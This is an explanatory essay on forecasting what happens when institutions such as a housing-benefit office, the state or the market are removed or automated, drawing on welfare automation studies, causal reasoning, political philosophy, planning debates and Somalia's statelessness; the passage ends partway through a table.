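# Predicting what happens when human institutions are removed or replaced by automated systems

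## What a forecast about removing an institution has to answer

People have argued for centuries about what would happen if parts of organised society disappeared, with political philosophers asking about the state and reformers about prisons, police forces and regulators. Computers have added the question of what happens if an institution keeps its name and duties, but software does the work that officials used to do. Any answer is a forecast, usually about a change that nobody has yet made in quite that form. Forecasters draw on thought experiments, the history of collapsed states and police strikes, economic models, expert judgement, simulations, and the record of public bodies that have already automated some of their decisions. Forecasting is difficult partly because forecasters use the same few words, such as "abolish", "replace" and "effect", for different things.

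A small example makes the terms easier to learn. Suppose a British town council runs a housing-benefit office. Housing benefit helps people on low incomes pay their rent. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), a ministry in London, oversees it, while local councils take the claims, check them and pay them. This council is short of money and is considering two plans. It could close the office and arrange nothing in its place (the law would forbid that, but the example ignores this), or it could keep the benefit and let software decide the claims.

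### Rules, organisations and functions

The economist Douglass North, in *Institutions and the Performance of Economies Over Time* (2005), described institutions as the rules of the game, meaning formal rules, informal norms and their enforcement, and organisations as the players. In his terms, the benefit regulations are an institution, and so is local landlords' habit of waiting a few weeks while a new tenant's claim goes through. The office and its staff are an organisation.

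Forecasts of removal nearly always concern both the rules and the organisation that runs them. Someone who imagines a country without courts imagines losing both the judges and the law they apply. An institution here means a lasting set of rules and roles together with the organisation that runs them. North's distinction between the two still matters, because a government can abolish one and keep the other. He pointed out that policy makers can change only the formal rules, and that this works as they hope only if the matching informal norms change too and enforcement goes roughly as they expected. If the office closes, the landlords might stay patient for a month or for several years, and no one could tell which from the regulations.

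A function is something an institution does for the people around it, whether or not anybody intended it. The standard account, *Manifest and Latent Functions* by the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1957), separates manifest functions, the useful consequences that people intend, from latent ones, which they neither intend nor recognise. One of its examples is the Hopi rain ceremony. A meteorologist can confirm that the ceremony brings no rain, but it regularly brings scattered members of the group together, and that may be much of what keeps them a group. A forecaster who looked only at the ceremony's stated purpose would predict that ending it would change nothing.

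The stated function of the housing-benefit office is to pay the right people the right amount. It might also serve unstated functions that don't appear in the council's budget. For example, a clerk might notice that a claimant can't read the letter in his hand, or a landlord might phone to check that a claim has been filed before he starts an eviction.

The idea is easy to abuse, since a clever person can find a hidden use for almost anything. Gans (1972), in *The Positive Functions of Poverty*, showed this by listing fifteen functions that poverty performs, most of them for people who are not poor. He drew two conclusions that a forecaster can use. First, a function for one group is often a harm to another. The old American city political machine, which Merton had studied, served working-class and business interests but hurt many middle-class reformers. Second, no social arrangement is indispensable,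 because one can usually suggest an alternative that would do the same job. A list of the functions that will end is therefore incomplete unless it names who benefited from them.

### Removal, replacement and partial change

Removal means ending an institution without arranging for anything to take over its functions. Replacement means transferring those functions from people to something else, in this report an automated system. A substitute is whatever takes over a function after a removal, whether or not anyone planned it, such as a church volunteer who helps with forms or a moneylender who covers the rent.

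Most real projects change only part of an institution. Jessel, in *The London borough using AI to solve temporary accommodation allocations*, describes a prototype at Newham council in east London. The council's head of AI says it does in under three seconds an allocation task that took caseworkers over three hours. That task is one step in a long process, and the rest of the housing service is unchanged. A forecaster who treats such a result as evidence about replacing the whole service has confused a question about one step with a question about the institution.

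"Automated system" also covers very different kinds of technology. The simplest is fixed rules in software. Test Valley Borough Council's *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy* warns claimants that the council will suspend a claim if they do not complete a review within one month of its letter. A program could apply that rule without any judgement, but this would remove an official's discretion to depart from it, for instance because she knows the claimant is in hospital. A statistical model gives each claim a score, learned from past cases, and DWP has used one to pick out housing-benefit claims for review. An AI agent carries out a series of steps by itself, such as reading the tenancy agreement, writing to the landlord and drafting the decision. DWP has sought a supplier for a related but more limited conversational system, which would route callers to the right official and offer some of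 them self-service, according to TechRadar's *UK Government department to use AI in benefits claims*.

These differences affect how well anyone can predict the results. The council can work out in advance what fixed rules will do with any claim it can describe, but it can only estimate a model's error rate, using claims it has already checked. An agent's behavior may depend on what claimants write to it, and claimants will learn what to write to influence it.

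### Five questions

Anyone who forecasts what will happen if the housing-benefit office closes answers five questions, explicitly or implicitly: which functions will end, what will replace the office, how people will change their behaviour, what period the forecast covers, and what the outcome is being compared with.

Indiana's welfare system shows how hard it is to identify even an institution's functions. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) studies what happened after the state hired IBM in the mid-2000s to process welfare applications online and by telephone. The state still made the final decision on who was eligible, so on paper the main function barely changed. But local caseworkers had each looked after a set of families and guided them through the paperwork. Under the new system, staff worked through tasks in a computerised queue, and callers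 reached a different operator every time. A year after the change, enrolment had fallen by 15% in food assistance, 24% in cash assistance for families and 4% in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Cash recipients had to prove their eligibility every six months and Medicaid recipients usually every twelve. The paper attributes much of the gap between programmes to such differences, so the guidance mattered most to people who needed it most often. The figures reflect everything that went wrong with the change, including lost documents and jammed phone lines, so they don't isolate the effect of losing face-to-face help.

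When an institution is removed, its work tends to shift to people outside its budget. Wu and Meyer note that after Florida replaced caseworkers with online questionnaires in 2004, thousands of community partners with little funding or training took on the job of giving clients computer access and help with their cases. A forecast based only on the state's payroll would have counted that shifted work as a saving.

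Changes in people's behaviour are harder to forecast. Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, a 2026 opinion piece, argues that many public services stay affordable only because slow and confusing procedures put eligible people off, and that citizens' own AI agents will remove this deterrent by filing every claim and appeal for them. Benefit appeals to DWP have risen by more than 60% since the first AI tools for benefits appeared in 2022. The timing fits the argument but doesn't show that the tools caused the rise. If the town's council sizes its software for this year's claims, it is assuming that people won't claim more when claiming becomes easier.

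A forecast has to specify the period it covers, because early results can mislead in both directions. Four years after Indiana gave up IBM's system at the end of 2009, Medicaid enrolment in the affected counties was still 2% lower than elsewhere. DWP's housing-benefit model, by contrast, looked better early on than it did later. Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports that DWP justified the national rollout with a pilot in which two out of three "high risk" claims turned out to be wrong. Over three years of ordinary use, the figure was one in three. This is a failure of external validity, which means how far a finding from one place, time or scale holds in another. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, concludes that the model performs badly. It plainly did worse than in the pilot, but we can't tell whether it beats picking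 claims at random without knowing the error rate among claims that nobody flagged.

The fifth question is about the counterfactual, which is what would have happened had the institution been kept, or removed, contrary to fact. Indiana's rollout began in October 2007, just before a deep recession pushed more families into need, so a simple count of claimants before and after would have mixed the effects of the two. Wu and Meyer could avoid this because the rollout stopped after 59 of the state's 92 counties. They compared those counties with most of the others, after checking that enrolment in the two groups had moved in parallel before the rollout. The town has no comparison group for its forecast, so it has to compare two possible futures, and the office won't stay as it is today in either. The software may seem poor compared with a well-staffed office but decent compared with the one the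 council can afford in five years.

A forecast also has to specify the form of its answer. The philosopher Daniel Little's essay *Predictions* lists several forms, from a single event on a given date, to a range, to only a direction of change. Little thinks forecasts of limited outcomes are defensible when they are ranges with probabilities, but forecasts of the total state of a society are not. A conditional forecast, which states the probability of an outcome given that a certain change is made, is defensible if handled with care. But the word "given" can make such a forecast misleading even when it is accurate.

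### Seeing an absence and causing one

Let X mean that a town has no housing-benefit office, and Y that a tenant there is behind on the rent. P(Y | X) is the probability of arrears in towns observed to have no office. P(Y | do(X)), in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is the probability of arrears if someone intervenes so that a town has no office. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) illustrates the difference with a barometer. Rain is likely when the reading is low, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't change the chance of rain.

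A made-up example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose 100 towns have equal numbers of tenants. Half the towns are poorer and half are richer, and most of the richer ones have had no office because they have fewer claimants.

| | With an office | Arrears there | Without an office | Arrears there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer towns | 40 | 20% | 10 | 30% |
| Richer towns | 10 | 5% | 40 | 10% |

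Across all the towns with an office, arrears average 17%. Across those without, they average 14%. Anyone comparing the towns as they stand would conclude that offices do slight harm. Yet within each kind of town, arrears are higher where there is no office. To find the effect of intervening, one weights each kind of town by its share of all towns, rather than by its share of the towns that happen to lack an office:

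P(Y | do(X)) = P(Y | X, poorer) × P(poorer) + P(Y | X, richer) × P(richer)

That gives an arrears rate of 20% with no offices anywhere and 12.5% with offices everywhere. Closing them all would raise arrears by 7.5 percentage points, whereas the raw comparison wrongly implied that arrears would fall.

Wealth here is a confounder, a common cause of both the absence and the outcome. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) works through the smallest possible case, in which a hidden factor with probability p determines both X and Y, and X has no effect on Y. Observing X then makes Y certain, but bringing X about leaves the probability of Y at p, which may be tiny. Large institutions come close to this case. A country without working courts has often been through a war, and the war accounts for some unknown part of its murder rate.

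The calculation above worked only because wealth was the sole confounder and somebody had measured it. Its arrears figures also came from towns that had long been without an office, where a charity may have taken over the office's work years ago. Those figures may not apply to a town that loses its office next month, because it would start without such a charity.

### The first caseworker and the last

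Suppose the council hires the office's six caseworkers one at a time, and each new caseworker reaches half of the eligible households still unpaid. With n caseworkers, the share of eligible households that are paid is 1 − (1/2)ⁿ.

| Caseworkers | Eligible households paid | Added by the latest hire (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – |
| 1 | 50% | 50 |
| 2 | 75% | 25 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 12.5 |
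| 4 | 93.8% | 6.3 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 3.1 |
| 6 | 98.4% | 1.6 |

The marginal effect of an institution is the effect of having slightly more or less of it. In this office, losing one caseworker causes a drop of 1.6 percentage points. The total effect is the effect of having the institution compared with not having it at all, which here is 98.4 points. If an analyst accurately measured the effect of losing the sixth caseworker and multiplied it by six, she would predict that closing the office causes a drop of about 9 points, which is too small by a factor of ten.

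Most good evidence about institutions comes from small changes, because governments seldom abolish a whole institution. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, examined closures of field offices of the US Social Security Administration, which help people apply for disability benefits but do not make the medical decisions. In the areas around a closed office, applications fell by 10% and the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16%. That was 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer awards per postal area each quarter, so most of the missing applicants would probably have qualified. The neighbouring offices that substituted for the closed ones became congested, and Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the fall in applications to this congestion and only 4% to longer drives.

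The study counted 118 closures in a country that still had around 1,230 field offices, so its estimates describe what happens when one office shuts and its neighbours stay open. Scaling them up to the closure of every office would wrongly assume that people could still use a neighbouring one.

The curve can have a different shape from the one in the table. A lone clerk with no payment system may achieve nothing, so the early units would matter less than the middle ones. An institution that mostly extorts money may have a negative total effect. The effect of the last unit alone isn't enough to work out the curve's shape. Rare events such as a strike by a whole police force attract so much attention because they come closer to showing a total effect.

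### Why deliberate action has results nobody foresaw

Even a forecaster who keeps all this straight will miss things, and Merton tried early in his career to say why. Muller, in *A Mertonian Toolkit*, quotes the opening of his 1936 essay on the unanticipated consequences of purposive action, which observes that virtually every contributor to social thought had touched on the problem. Merton's own contribution was to sort the causes. He was careful to add that an unforeseen result need not be an unwelcome one. He named five causes, given here with the housing-benefit office as the example:

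- Ignorance: the council does not know what the clerks do all day, and finding out would cost time and money it would rather spend elsewhere.
- Error: it assumes that what worked before will work again, because putting parking permits online went smoothly.
- The "imperious immediacy of interest": it wants this year's saving so badly that it does not look at next year's evictions.
- Basic values: councillors who hold that people should manage their own affairs, or that no machine should ever judge a person, act on the principle and do not ask about its consequences.
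- Self-defeating prediction: the forecast becomes public, and people act on it.

The last of these arises only in forecasts about people. If the council publishes an estimate that closing the office will put 300 families out of their homes, a local charity may hire two advisers the following week and prevent the evictions. The estimate would then be recorded as a mistake.

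## Thought experiments about abolishing the state or the market

No one can run a controlled experiment on abolishing government across many similar countries, so people have mostly used thought experiments to predict what would happen. They imagine the institution gone, hold certain facts about people and their surroundings fixed, and reason about what those people would do next.

Predictions about closing the housing-benefit office depend on which facts one assumes will stay the same. Suppose a councillor assumes that landlords will still wait a few weeks for late rent, as they do now. She will predict few evictions. Her colleague thinks landlords wait only because the office usually pays in the end, so he predicts evictions within months. Both imagine the same closure, but they disagree about why landlords wait. Identifying the disputed fact before arguing about the conclusion is useful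 because it can often be checked, in this case by asking landlords.

### Life without a government

In *Leviathan* (1651), written after years of civil war in England, Hobbes imagined people with no "common power to keep them all in awe", but otherwise as he believed them to be. They are roughly equal, because the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with help. They often want the same things, and some enjoy conquest. But most of the argument rests on distrust, which he called diffidence. A farmer with no plan to take his neighbour's land can't be sure the neighbour won't try to take his, so the safest course is to strike first, and the neighbour can work this out too. A few aggressive people are therefore enough to make everyone else dangerous. Nobody plants or builds much, because nobody expects to keep the result.

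Hobbes used "war" to mean a known readiness to fight, just as bad weather means a tendency to rain over many days and not just one shower. This definition supports his economic point, since fear alone can stop people from planting. It also makes his prediction hard to refute, because a stateless region with little fighting might still count as at war.

Hobbes offered three pieces of evidence for his account of life without government. He observed that people lock their doors even where there are laws and officers. He thought that peoples in America lived without government beyond the family, but he knew little about them, and some, such as the Haudenosaunee of the north-east, had councils and a confederacy. He also pointed to countries that fell into civil war after living under a peaceful government. This last example is confounded, since the fighting may do more of the damage than the loss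 of the government.

Hobbes's remaining example is probably the best objection to his prediction. Kings have no power above them, and he described them as gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other. Yet he admitted that this does not produce the misery he predicted for individuals, because kings protect the work of their subjects. If the lack of a common power were enough to ruin people, it should ruin states too. A Hobbesian can reply that states are less vulnerable than people, since a state doesn't sleep and one person can't kill it. That seems right, but it makes the prediction depend on how exposed people are once the government has gone. A clan or a neighbourhood watch that guards its members at night gives them some of a state's security. Hobbes's prediction fits best where people face each other alone, and few real cases of removing a government would leave them that isolated.

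In *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), Locke also removed government but kept a moral law that Hobbes had left out, one that people can know by reason without any legislature. Under this law, nobody ought to harm another person's life, health, liberty or possessions, anyone may punish those who do, and promises are binding, even between a Swiss and a Native American bargaining in the woods. Locke therefore predicted a milder outcome than Hobbes did. He expected insecurity and feuds, mainly because people judge badly in their own cases. Victims punish too harshly, offenders won't condemn themselves, and bystanders don't care enough to act. In his account, people without a government lack a settled and known law, an impartial judge, and enough power to carry out the sentence.

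The list shows that people need these three services, but not that a single organisation has to supply them all and forbid anyone else to do so. If most people recognise roughly the same moral law, they could hire a judge. Locke would answer that offenders resist, which makes punishing them dangerous, so a hired judge's verdict might not be enforced. But people could hire enforcers too. Locke also warned that whether having a government is better than having none depends on the kind of government. He thought people were better off with no government than under an absolute monarch, who judges his own case and has a multitude at his command.

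### Whether private protection would grow into a state

Before taking up the question of hired enforcers, the philosopher Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) which anarchy one should compare with the state. Nozick thought that even the worst anarchy, the kind Hobbes described, would be better than the worst possible state, including future ones. A cautious person who used the minimax rule, which judges each option by its worst outcome, would therefore choose anarchy. He also didn't trust anyone's probabilities enough to calculate an expected value. He settled on an anarchy in which people generally behave as they should, the best that one could reasonably hope for, and asked whether a state would arise even there.

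Nozick thought a state would arise from anarchy. Neighbours would begin by defending each other, but then everyone would always be on call, and a quarrelsome member could summon the rest whenever he liked. So some people would sell protection as a business and work out procedures for deciding who is in the right. Eventually clients of two agencies would have a dispute, and the agencies would disagree about who was right. If one agency always wins the resulting fights, customers leave the loser. If each wins near its own headquarters, they end up with separate territories. If they are evenly matched, they get tired of fighting and agree on a judge. In all three cases, nearly everyone in an area comes under one system. Nozick thought protection differs from goods such as cars, which are still useful when better ones exist, because a weaker agency can't protect its clients against a stronger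 one.

The dominant agency then forbids outsiders to enforce justice against its clients by methods it considers too risky. Nozick called an agency with this monopoly an ultraminimal state. Because it has stopped the outsiders from enforcing their own rights, it owes them compensation, which it can provide by protecting them too. It is then a minimal state, and by his account nobody's rights have been violated in the process.

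Nozick's argument is weakest when the agencies are evenly matched. In that case many firms survive, customers can still switch between them, and the firms share courts by contract. Nozick counted this as "one unified federal judicial system", but an anarchist could accept his argument up to this point and say that this arrangement is what she had hoped for. Nozick's best defence is that the shared courts must act against any firm that ignores them, and an organisation able to do that to every firm in the area is a state in all but name. So if the firms stay roughly equal, the disagreement is partly over what to call the result. They won't stay equal if larger firms can provide protection much more cheaply or effectively, and in that case Nozick's prediction looks better.

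The economist Murray Rothbard, who wanted no state at all, raised a more basic objection in a chapter that Mises Daily reprinted as *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*. He argued that no real state had begun as innocently as Nozick described. Nozick had already said that his account would be illuminating even if no state ever arose that way, because it shows how one could. That is a fair answer in philosophy, but a forecaster needs to know how likely the process is, and Nozick didn't claim to know.

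In *The Machinery of Freedom*, the economist David Friedman starts from much the same place but predicts that the firms will stay separate, reasoning that fighting is expensive. A protection firm that goes to war has to pay its men for the risk of dying, and its customers can leave for a firm that arbitrates disputes and charges less. A government at war can bill taxpayers, who can't switch to a competitor. So firms sign arbitration contracts in advance and courts compete for their business, which means that firms buy law itself on a market. The prediction depends on there being many firms. Friedman accepts that two or three could easily combine and become a government, but he expects there to be many more.

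I think the economist Tyler Cowen made the hardest objection to this in 1992. The firms need a way to stop a rogue that ignores arbitration, but if they can jointly boycott or overpower it, they can do the same to an honest newcomer that undercuts their prices. Friedman replied that the firms don't need a joint organisation. Each pair has its own contract, which each firm keeps because it wants to go on doing business with the other. That answers the objection provided that firms meet often, notice cheating and care about future business.

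The philosopher Michael Huemer reached a similar conclusion in *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013), relying more on ordinary psychology. He argued that most people dislike violence, and that even those who don't would risk more than they stood to gain by fighting a near equal. He added that if people were as predatory as Hobbes supposed, giving one group of them most of the weapons would be very dangerous. Huemer imagined governments gradually handing over policing to security firms and disputes to arbitrators, until people had got used to doing without the state. He did not predict that order would survive a sudden collapse.

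Private guards and arbitrators already do some of this work, but they do it under a state. The loser in a commercial arbitration often pays because a public court would otherwise make him pay, and Nozick noted that a contract to respect a private verdict itself needs someone to enforce it. The success of private arbitration today is therefore a marginal effect, observed while public courts remain, and may not predict what would happen if they were abolished.

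Private firms would find it harder to protect people from foreign armies than from burglars. Defence against an invader protects everyone in the area whether or not they have paid, so a firm would struggle to charge for it. Friedman's chapter on the subject is titled "National Defense: The Hard Problem". Econlib quotes the philosopher Anthony de Jasay, who was sympathetic to anarchy, conceding in 1997 that an anarchic society "may not be well equipped to resist military conquest". Huemer replied that some places have no threatening neighbours, that a hostile population can make occupation very difficult, and that the experiment should start where the danger is smallest. This is sensible, but it limits the prediction to a society with peaceful neighbours, which would presumably be states.

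### A game in which order and disorder are both stable

A simple game shows why intelligent people can keep disagreeing about what would happen without a state. Two neighbours with no police each decide, every season, whether to respect the other's crops or steal them. If both respect them, each gets a reward R = 3. If both steal, each gets P = 1. If only one steals, the thief gets T = 5 and the victim gets S = 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma because, in a single season, each neighbour does better by stealing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither steals than that both do.

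Repeating the game changes things. Suppose each neighbour threatens to respect the other's crops until the first theft and to steal in every season after it. Let the discount factor δ be the weight that each puts on next season's payoff compared with this season's. A neighbour who always cooperates gets 3 every season, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). One who steals now gets 5 once and then 1 in every later season, which comes to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Honesty pays at least as well when

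δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

| Discount factor | Respect throughout | Steal now, then face retaliation | Mutual theft from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 10.0 |

Above 0.5, the threat can keep order without a government. But mutual theft is still an equilibrium, meaning a pattern in which nobody gains by changing only his own behaviour. If my neighbour is going to steal every season whatever I do, I get 0 by behaving well and 1 by stealing back, whether the value is 0.4 or 0.9. Many patterns in between are stable too. So knowing the payoffs and knowing that people are patient isn't enough to predict the outcome. Hobbes's forecast matches the equilibrium of mutual theft and Friedman's matches the orderly one, and the game gives no reason to prefer either.

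It does show what a government could change. Suppose a reliable court fines every theft by 3. Stealing from an honest neighbour now yields 2, less than the 3 from honesty, and stealing from a thief yields −2, less than the 0 from staying honest. Mutual theft is no longer stable, and order no longer depends on patience. Abolishing the court makes mutual theft stable again, but not certain. This assumes that the court catches every thief and steals nothing itself, and Hobbes's critics would dispute both assumptions.

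The size of the community matters as well. Suppose that the community identifies a thief only with probability q and punishes him from then on. Stealing gains 2 today. It costs 2 in every later season, but only if the others find out who did it, so honesty pays when

2 ≤ q × 2δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/(1 + q)

The threshold stays at 0.5 in a village where everybody finds out (q = 1), but rises to 0.8 in a city where victims identify one thief in four. This fits Hobbes's exception for families and is a reason to doubt that customs that keep order in a village would also do so in a city.

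Permanent retaliation also means that a single mistake can end cooperation for good. If there is a 1% chance each season that somebody wrongly believes he has been robbed, cooperation has about a 37% chance of lasting a hundred seasons. With milder punishments, cooperation can survive more mistakes, but the punishments deter less. Nozick saw the same difficulty in feuds, where even if one side announces that it has finished, the other can't be sure the announcement is sincere.

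The outcome would therefore depend heavily on what people expect of each other when the state is removed. Somalia still had clan elders and customary law when it lost its central government in 1991, and a country without similar institutions might have fared differently. Researchers have since put AI agents into a simulated state of nature to see which pattern they settle into.

### Replacing the market with a planner

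Economists have debated the reverse experiment, which keeps the government and removes the market, for a century. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state would be unable to calculate how best to use its resources. Suppose the state owns all the steel and timber and wants to build a bridge. Nobody buys or sells either material, so neither has a price, and the planner can't tell whether a steel or a timber bridge would use up less of what people need elsewhere. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could find prices by trial and error, raising them when there was a shortage and lowering them when there was a surplus (recounted in Fernández Salguero, 2026, *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*).

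Friedrich Hayek answered in 1945, and people still disagree about what he meant. Parson (2020), in *Max*, reads him as arguing mainly that the data were too vast and changed too fast for planners to handle in practice. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) takes the argument to be about knowledge itself, which is dispersed and bound to particular situations, so no single mind ever has all of it. The difference matters because faster computers solve the first problem but may not solve the second. Hayek's own words favour the second reading. He wrote that the information is "never given to a single mind", in a passage that *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) quotes at length. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, describes such knowledge as situated, meaning that it matters who holds it and where, and tacit, meaning that its holder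 may be unable to put it into words. For example, a baker may know which of her customers will take yesterday's muffins at half price without ever having written it down.

Lange thought that computers had settled the matter. In 1967 he called the market a computing device of the pre-electronic age, according to Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023). The article also cites the economists Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela, who reply that he mistook a problem of knowledge for one of computation.

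An invented economy with two goods shows the difference. Each unit of steel takes 0.4 units of electricity to make, and each unit of electricity uses up 0.1 units of steel. Households want 50 units of electricity and 19 of steel. If e and s are the total amounts to produce, then

e = 0.4s + 50 and s = 0.1e + 19

which gives e = 60 and s = 25. A planner with millions of goods solves the same kind of problem with a bigger table, and that is now a job for a computer. The numbers in the table have to come from somewhere, though. Suppose the manager of the steelworks claims to need 0.5 units of electricity per unit of steel, because he would like some to spare. The computer then orders about 62.6 units of electricity and 25.3 of steel, and the steelworks receives about 2.5 units more electricity than it needs. The arithmetic is perfect. A faster machine would have produced the same wrong plan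 sooner.

Some supporters of planning accept this. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020) holds that even planning's opponents no longer see computation as an issue, but grants that the objection from knowledge is "still very valid" because a planner might not know what to compute. A stronger computer doesn't conflict with a mathematical version of Mises's argument either. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) restricts its theorems to policy makers with human limits on what they can know. It excludes any all-knowing planner, so the theorems don't show how one would perform.

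Running the experiment in software still depends on hidden assumptions. Fernández Salguero put a planner and two kinds of simulated market through the same invented economies of 150 sectors. He measured their losses on a scale that combined unmet demand, inequality, corruption and other harms. The planner averaged about 0.10 and the markets about 0.31 and 0.27. He says this doesn't establish that planning is better, and he lists reasons to distrust the result. Only the planner used the table of what each industry needs from the others. In a typical run, 41% of sectors had no firm in them. The code also fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero.

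### What an unlimited computer would leave unsolved

Parson takes a more direct approach. He imagines an AI planner called Max with unlimited capacity to calculate, so any problem that remains must have another cause. Resources are still scarce, and people still choose what to consume, do jobs and mostly work in firms. He does not assume that Max has all the data it needs. He then considers three versions of this thought experiment.

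In the first version, which Parson calls Quantity Max, the AI sets what each firm receives and what it must produce, and the totals all match. But managers still have information about their firms that the AI lacks, and they can skim off supplies, cut quality or mistreat their staff. More detailed orders would help, but they would remove any reason to have human managers. Parson rejects this version, and more computing power would not fix it.

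Price Max sets every price and lets firms respond, much as Lange proposed. Managers can keep some of the profit, so they have a reason to run their firms well. But to set the right prices, Max needs the information a market would have revealed. Parson thinks this is now plausible, given sensors, company accounts and purchase records, and points out that firms such as Amazon already plan enormous operations internally. I don't find that example very reassuring, because Amazon plans inside a market and can look up what trucks, warehouses and labour cost when other people are bidding for them. A planner that had replaced the market wouldn't have those prices to look up. Parson also assumes that sensors, incentives and penalties for false reports would keep the problem of tacit knowledge manageable, an assumption he himself calls contestable.

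His preferred version, Pigovian Max, is named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities that harm third parties. Buyers and sellers agree on a price as they do now. Max then adds a tax for harms such as pollution, or a subsidy for wider benefits, before the buyer and seller commit to the deal. It doesn't need to work out the price of everything, because the market has already done most of that. So even with unlimited computing power allowed, his preferred alternative to the market keeps the market and corrects it.

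More computing power answers several of the old objections, since a computer can solve the equations and revise them minute by minute, which human planners could not. Machine learning has probably weakened the argument from tacit knowledge too, because a model trained on thousands of a skilled buyer's past decisions can learn what the buyer couldn't explain. These advances help less when people gain by giving false information, or when facts don't exist until somebody tries something, such as what people would pay for a product no one has offered. Parson has Max find out by encouraging small experiments, and he allows that it might do research and invent things itself. Max would still have to offer its inventions to people to learn whether they wanted them.

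Calculation also cannot decide what the economy is for. Parson reduces the choice to four numbers: how much to dislike inequality, how much weight to give the future relative to the present, how much to avoid risk, and how to weigh material goods against things like a clean environment. He would leave these to some democratic process. Anyone who could shift the numbers slightly in their own favour would gain more than any monopolist does today, and the machine's apparent neutrality might hide the change. Voters can remove a bad government, but Econlib argues that they could hardly remove an AI that governed them. A constitution could require voters to set the four numbers regularly, but somebody would still have to make sure that Max used the values they chose.

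### The case for leaving things alone

Hayek's argument about prices resembles an older one about customs. Edmund Burke, attacking the French revolutionaries in 1790, argued that each person has only a small stock of reason and would do better to draw on what nations had built up over centuries. If an old institution contains knowledge that nobody can state, a thought experiment will leave that knowledge out, and the forecast will be too optimistic about removing the institution.

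The English writer G. K. Chesterton gave the idea its best-known form in 1929. A reformer finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer tells him that he may be allowed to destroy it once he can say what it is for. But knowing an institution's purpose doesn't reveal its latent functions. Indiana's officials could have explained why their welfare offices existed and still not have known how much the caseworkers' guidance mattered.

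Karl Popper's argument for small steps, in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), owes less to respect for tradition. He thought that reformers will always make mistakes, and he wanted them to be able to notice. If they change one thing at a time, they can compare the result with what they expected and undo it if necessary, whereas if they remake a whole society, they can't tell which change caused which result and will find it hard to go back. As a way of learning, this seems to me by far the strongest of the three approaches. But small steps show only marginal effects, and some changes have to be made all at once, such as Sweden's move from driving on the left to driving on the right in a single night in 1967.

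The obvious problem with this caution is that it would have protected slavery. A planter in 1830 could have said that slavery was ancient, that it was bound up with the rest of society, and that nobody could foresee what would follow abolition. But slavery's survival didn't show that it served society as a whole, because the people who profited from it had the power to preserve it. Chesterton's argument can reasonably be defended, since people knew the purpose of slavery and that purpose gave nobody a good reason to keep it. Burke's is harder to defend because it gives weight to age alone. Some wrongs are also bad enough that people shouldn't have to wait for a reliable forecast before ending them.

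In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to tell caution from mere attachment to the present. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity and decreasing it would both make things worse, she should explain why the present level is best. She may have a good explanation, such as that people have adapted to the present level or that the change itself would be disruptive or risky. If she has none, she may simply prefer what she is used to.

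Suppose a councillor opposes changing the one-month deadline for returning a housing-benefit review, whether to six weeks or to two. Under the reversal test, she has to explain why a month is right. Bostrom and Ord added a second version for people who are still unsure. In this version, the post slows down and claimants lose two weeks of their month, so the council gives them two more. Later the post recovers, which leaves claimants with six weeks. If the councillor would not take the extra two weeks back, she has some reason to think that six weeks would have been better all along.

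The test works well for deadlines, budgets and staff numbers, where it is easy to imagine a change in either direction. It can show that a council has no good reason to employ exactly six caseworkers and should perhaps try five or seven. It is much less useful in arguing for closing the office, because doubting that six is the best number is no reason to think zero would be better.

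## Evidence from state collapse and police strikes

Whole institutions sometimes disappear. Somalia lost its central government in January 1991 and had no effective replacement for well over a decade. Police forces have gone on strike for days at a time, leaving cities with half their usual patrols or fewer. But whatever caused each collapse or strike may also have had effects of its own.

### Somalia without a government

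General Siad Barre ruled Somalia from a coup in 1969 until rebels overthrew him in 1991. In *Better off stateless*, Leeson (2007) describes a government that took far more from Somalis than it provided. It nationalised land and most industry and made "gossip" a capital offence. By the end of the 1980s, it was spending 90% of its recurrent budget on the military and administration, and less than 1% of GDP on economic and social services. To find out whether Somalis were better off without it, Leeson, an economist, compared the government's last years (1985–1990) with the latest years without one (2000–2005), using all 18 development indicators available for both periods.

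Fourteen of the indicators improved, access to water stayed the same, and literacy and school enrolment got worse. Reported income per head fell from $836 to $600, but Leeson recorded that change as unknown because false factory reports, weapons production and foreign aid had inflated the earlier figure.

| Indicator | 1985–1990 | 2000–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 46.0 | 48.5 |
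| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 152 | 115 |
| Maternal deaths per 100,000 births | 1,600 | 1,100 |
| People living on less than $1 a day | 60% | 43% |
| People with access to a health facility | 28% | 55% |
| Telephones per 1,000 people | 1.9 | 14.9 |
| Adult literacy | 24% | 19% |
| School enrolment, all levels | 12.9% | 7.5% |

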